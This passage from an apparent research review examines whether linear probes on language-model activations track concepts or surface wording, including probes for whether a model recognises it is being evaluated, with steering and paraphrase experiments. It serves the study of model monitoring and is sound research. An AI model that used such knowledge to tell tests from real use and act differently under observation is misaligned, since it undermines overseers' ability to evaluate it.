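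The finding also affects how to interpret the most encouraging result of Nayan and colleagues. They trained a probe on some prompts from the same test set and tested it on rewritten versions of others. Its AUROC stayed at 0.98 or higher, even as the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B's own answers fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. They conclude that rewriting affects the model's behaviour but not its internal representation. The probe may instead have recognised vocabulary and format that survived the rewriting. Running the word-counting classifier on the rewritten prompts would help to decide between these explanations.

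Researchers still commonly derive a probe from controlled prompts and then test it on confounded data. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, derived their probe from 16 pairs of prompts with the same wording except for the statement that the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. They then tested the probe on real chats from one dataset and honesty tests from another, so it could again succeed by telling the datasets apart. At the best layer, the probe had an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models. Random directions did worse, so not just any direction would work, but the probe may still have followed differences in style.

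Adding the direction to the activations made models mention evaluation more often. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average rating rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points in the models that Heidari and colleagues tested with this method. The direction therefore influences what models write, but a direction that represented only the word "evaluator" might have the same effect.

### Probes that partly withstand misleading words

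Some probes still work when a text's wording suggests the wrong label. *Structured but Silent* tested probes for three properties of a user's query: whether answering it requires outside information, whether it requires processing beyond a simple lookup, and whether it changes something in the world, such as a booking. For part of the training data, a language model wrote eight queries for each of 210 scenarios, one for every combination of the three properties, so the subject alone couldn't reveal which properties a query had.

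The misleading test queries each contained words that suggested the wrong label for one property. One of them asks how many cables a report titled "Current Stock" lists, after stating that it lists 44. The title suggests a need for live data, but the query already contains the answer. The probes did much worse on these queries than on the main test, but they stayed well ahead of a classifier that counted words. The accuracies for the property that each query was designed to obscure show where the probes kept their advantage:

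| Method | Outside information | Processing | Change in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 61.0 | 44.3 | 79.5 |
| E5, a separate sentence encoder | 55.8 | 55.7 | 75.3 |
| Probes on Llama 3.1 8B | 72.7 | 67.1 | 97.3 |

The word-counting classifier scored below 50% on processing, as expected if the wording had misled it. The probes scored higher than both text-based methods on all three properties, and probes on three other models had similar overall scores. When all three properties had to be right, the Llama probes' lead over the best text-based method grew from 8 points on the main test to about 22 on the misleading queries. This is good evidence that the activations contain information those methods missed. It is still unclear how much of that information a stronger text encoder could recover, and even the best probes got more than a third of the misleading queries wrong.

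Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, looked for the influence of wording without rewriting any text. Their probes identified the relation between two named things, such as a bridge and the river it crosses. The model had to fill in both names in a sentence that left them blank, and the probes used its activations just before it wrote the second name. With five examples of each of five relations, accuracy was about 90% in four models. With 16 relations, the average $F_1$ score was between 67% and 72%.

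The probes were linear and used the contributions of individual attention heads, each of which is a sum over the earlier tokens. The evidence for a prediction therefore splits exactly into one part per token. Popovič and Färber compared these parts with how typical each token was of the predicted relation in the training examples. "Bridge", for instance, often accompanies the relation "crosses" without expressing it. The average rank correlation was only 0.095 to 0.115. Slightly under half of the positive evidence came from typical tokens, and 5.3% to 7.7% of the probes' errors closely followed these tokens. Popovič and Färber concluded that wording contributes to the predictions but is not the main factor.

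This conclusion is plausible but not secure. A probe that relies on typical words usually gets the right answer, so examining its errors is a poor way to detect that reliance. The probe learned from only five examples per relation, and a list of typical words from so few sentences will miss many relevant ones. If "river" didn't occur in the examples for "crosses", the list would omit it. Attention in earlier layers also transfers information between tokens, so evidence assigned to one token may come from another.

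Their own results also suggest that the probes may have relied on vocabulary. Probes were more precise for relations whose example sentences used similar vocabulary. For Llama 3.1 8B, the $F_1$ score was 99.2% for the constellation a star belongs to and 39.8% for "part of", which can appear in almost any kind of text. Relations with few possible answers also scored higher, so vocabulary may not be the cause. Rewriting the sentences without their typical words, while keeping the relation clear, would test this directly.

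### Building a crossed dataset

A common procedure underlies these experiments, although none of them carries out every step:

1. Name the intended concept, list the features of wording that usually accompany it, and decide how to label text in which they conflict.
2. Write or collect examples of every combination, with several sources for each. Where possible, use pairs of texts that differ in only one respect.
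3. Fit one probe on ordinary text and another on the crossed examples. Give the same examples to a classifier that has access only to the text.
4. Report the score for each combination separately, and test on sources and methods of rewriting that played no part in training.

Reporting accuracy for each combination of context and format matters because an average can hide the confound. If the four parts of Devbunova's dataset had equal weight, the standard probe would score 51% on context, about the same as guessing. The separate figures show that the probe is detecting benchmark format, which it identifies correctly 98% of the time.

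Rewritten text is often unnatural, so a drop in a probe's accuracy may reflect unfamiliar input instead of reliance on wording. Haller and colleagues found that true and false statements became harder to separate as the text grew more unusual, even with newly fitted probes. Researchers can estimate the effect of unfamiliarity by making equally unusual changes that leave the suspected cue in place. In the nonsense-word experiment, for example, the experimenters could also have tested a probe for a property that doesn't depend on meaning, such as whether a noun is plural, and checked how far its accuracy fell.

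Rewriting can also introduce new cues. Some of DeepSeek's versions of chat messages included an answer to the question. The standard probe classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice versions as "evaluation" before Devbunova removed these answers, and 94% to 95% after. DeepSeek had rewritten only one of the four parts, so any other habits in its writing would also identify that part. Putting genuine benchmark questions through the same process would remove this difference.

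Even a careful paraphrase may change the result. Nayan and colleagues had a language model choose the best of three neutral paraphrases of each test prompt. Thirteen of 36 models then became significantly worse at recognising evaluation, while others improved. A single paraphrase is therefore no more neutral than the original prompt, and several independent ones give a fairer estimate.

Some concepts can't be fully separated from wording. *Structured but Silent* labels queries according to their verbs, so "find a hotel" never counts as a change in the world, whatever the user intends to do next. A probe that recognises verbs such as "book" and "delete" has therefore learned much of what the label means, and its use of those verbs isn't a confound. A word like "wait" in a step-by-step solution may also be part of the reasoning, since it can mark where the writer reconsiders an answer.

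Test recognition has the same difficulty. Devbunova labelled the rewritten chat messages as deployment based on their origin. But few users format their messages to a chatbot as a question with four labelled options, so the text alone is reasonable grounds for suspecting a test. The standard probe's answers for 94.5% of these messages are errors if its target is a prompt's true origin, which the text may not reveal, but they may be correct if the target is what a reader could reasonably infer from the prompt.
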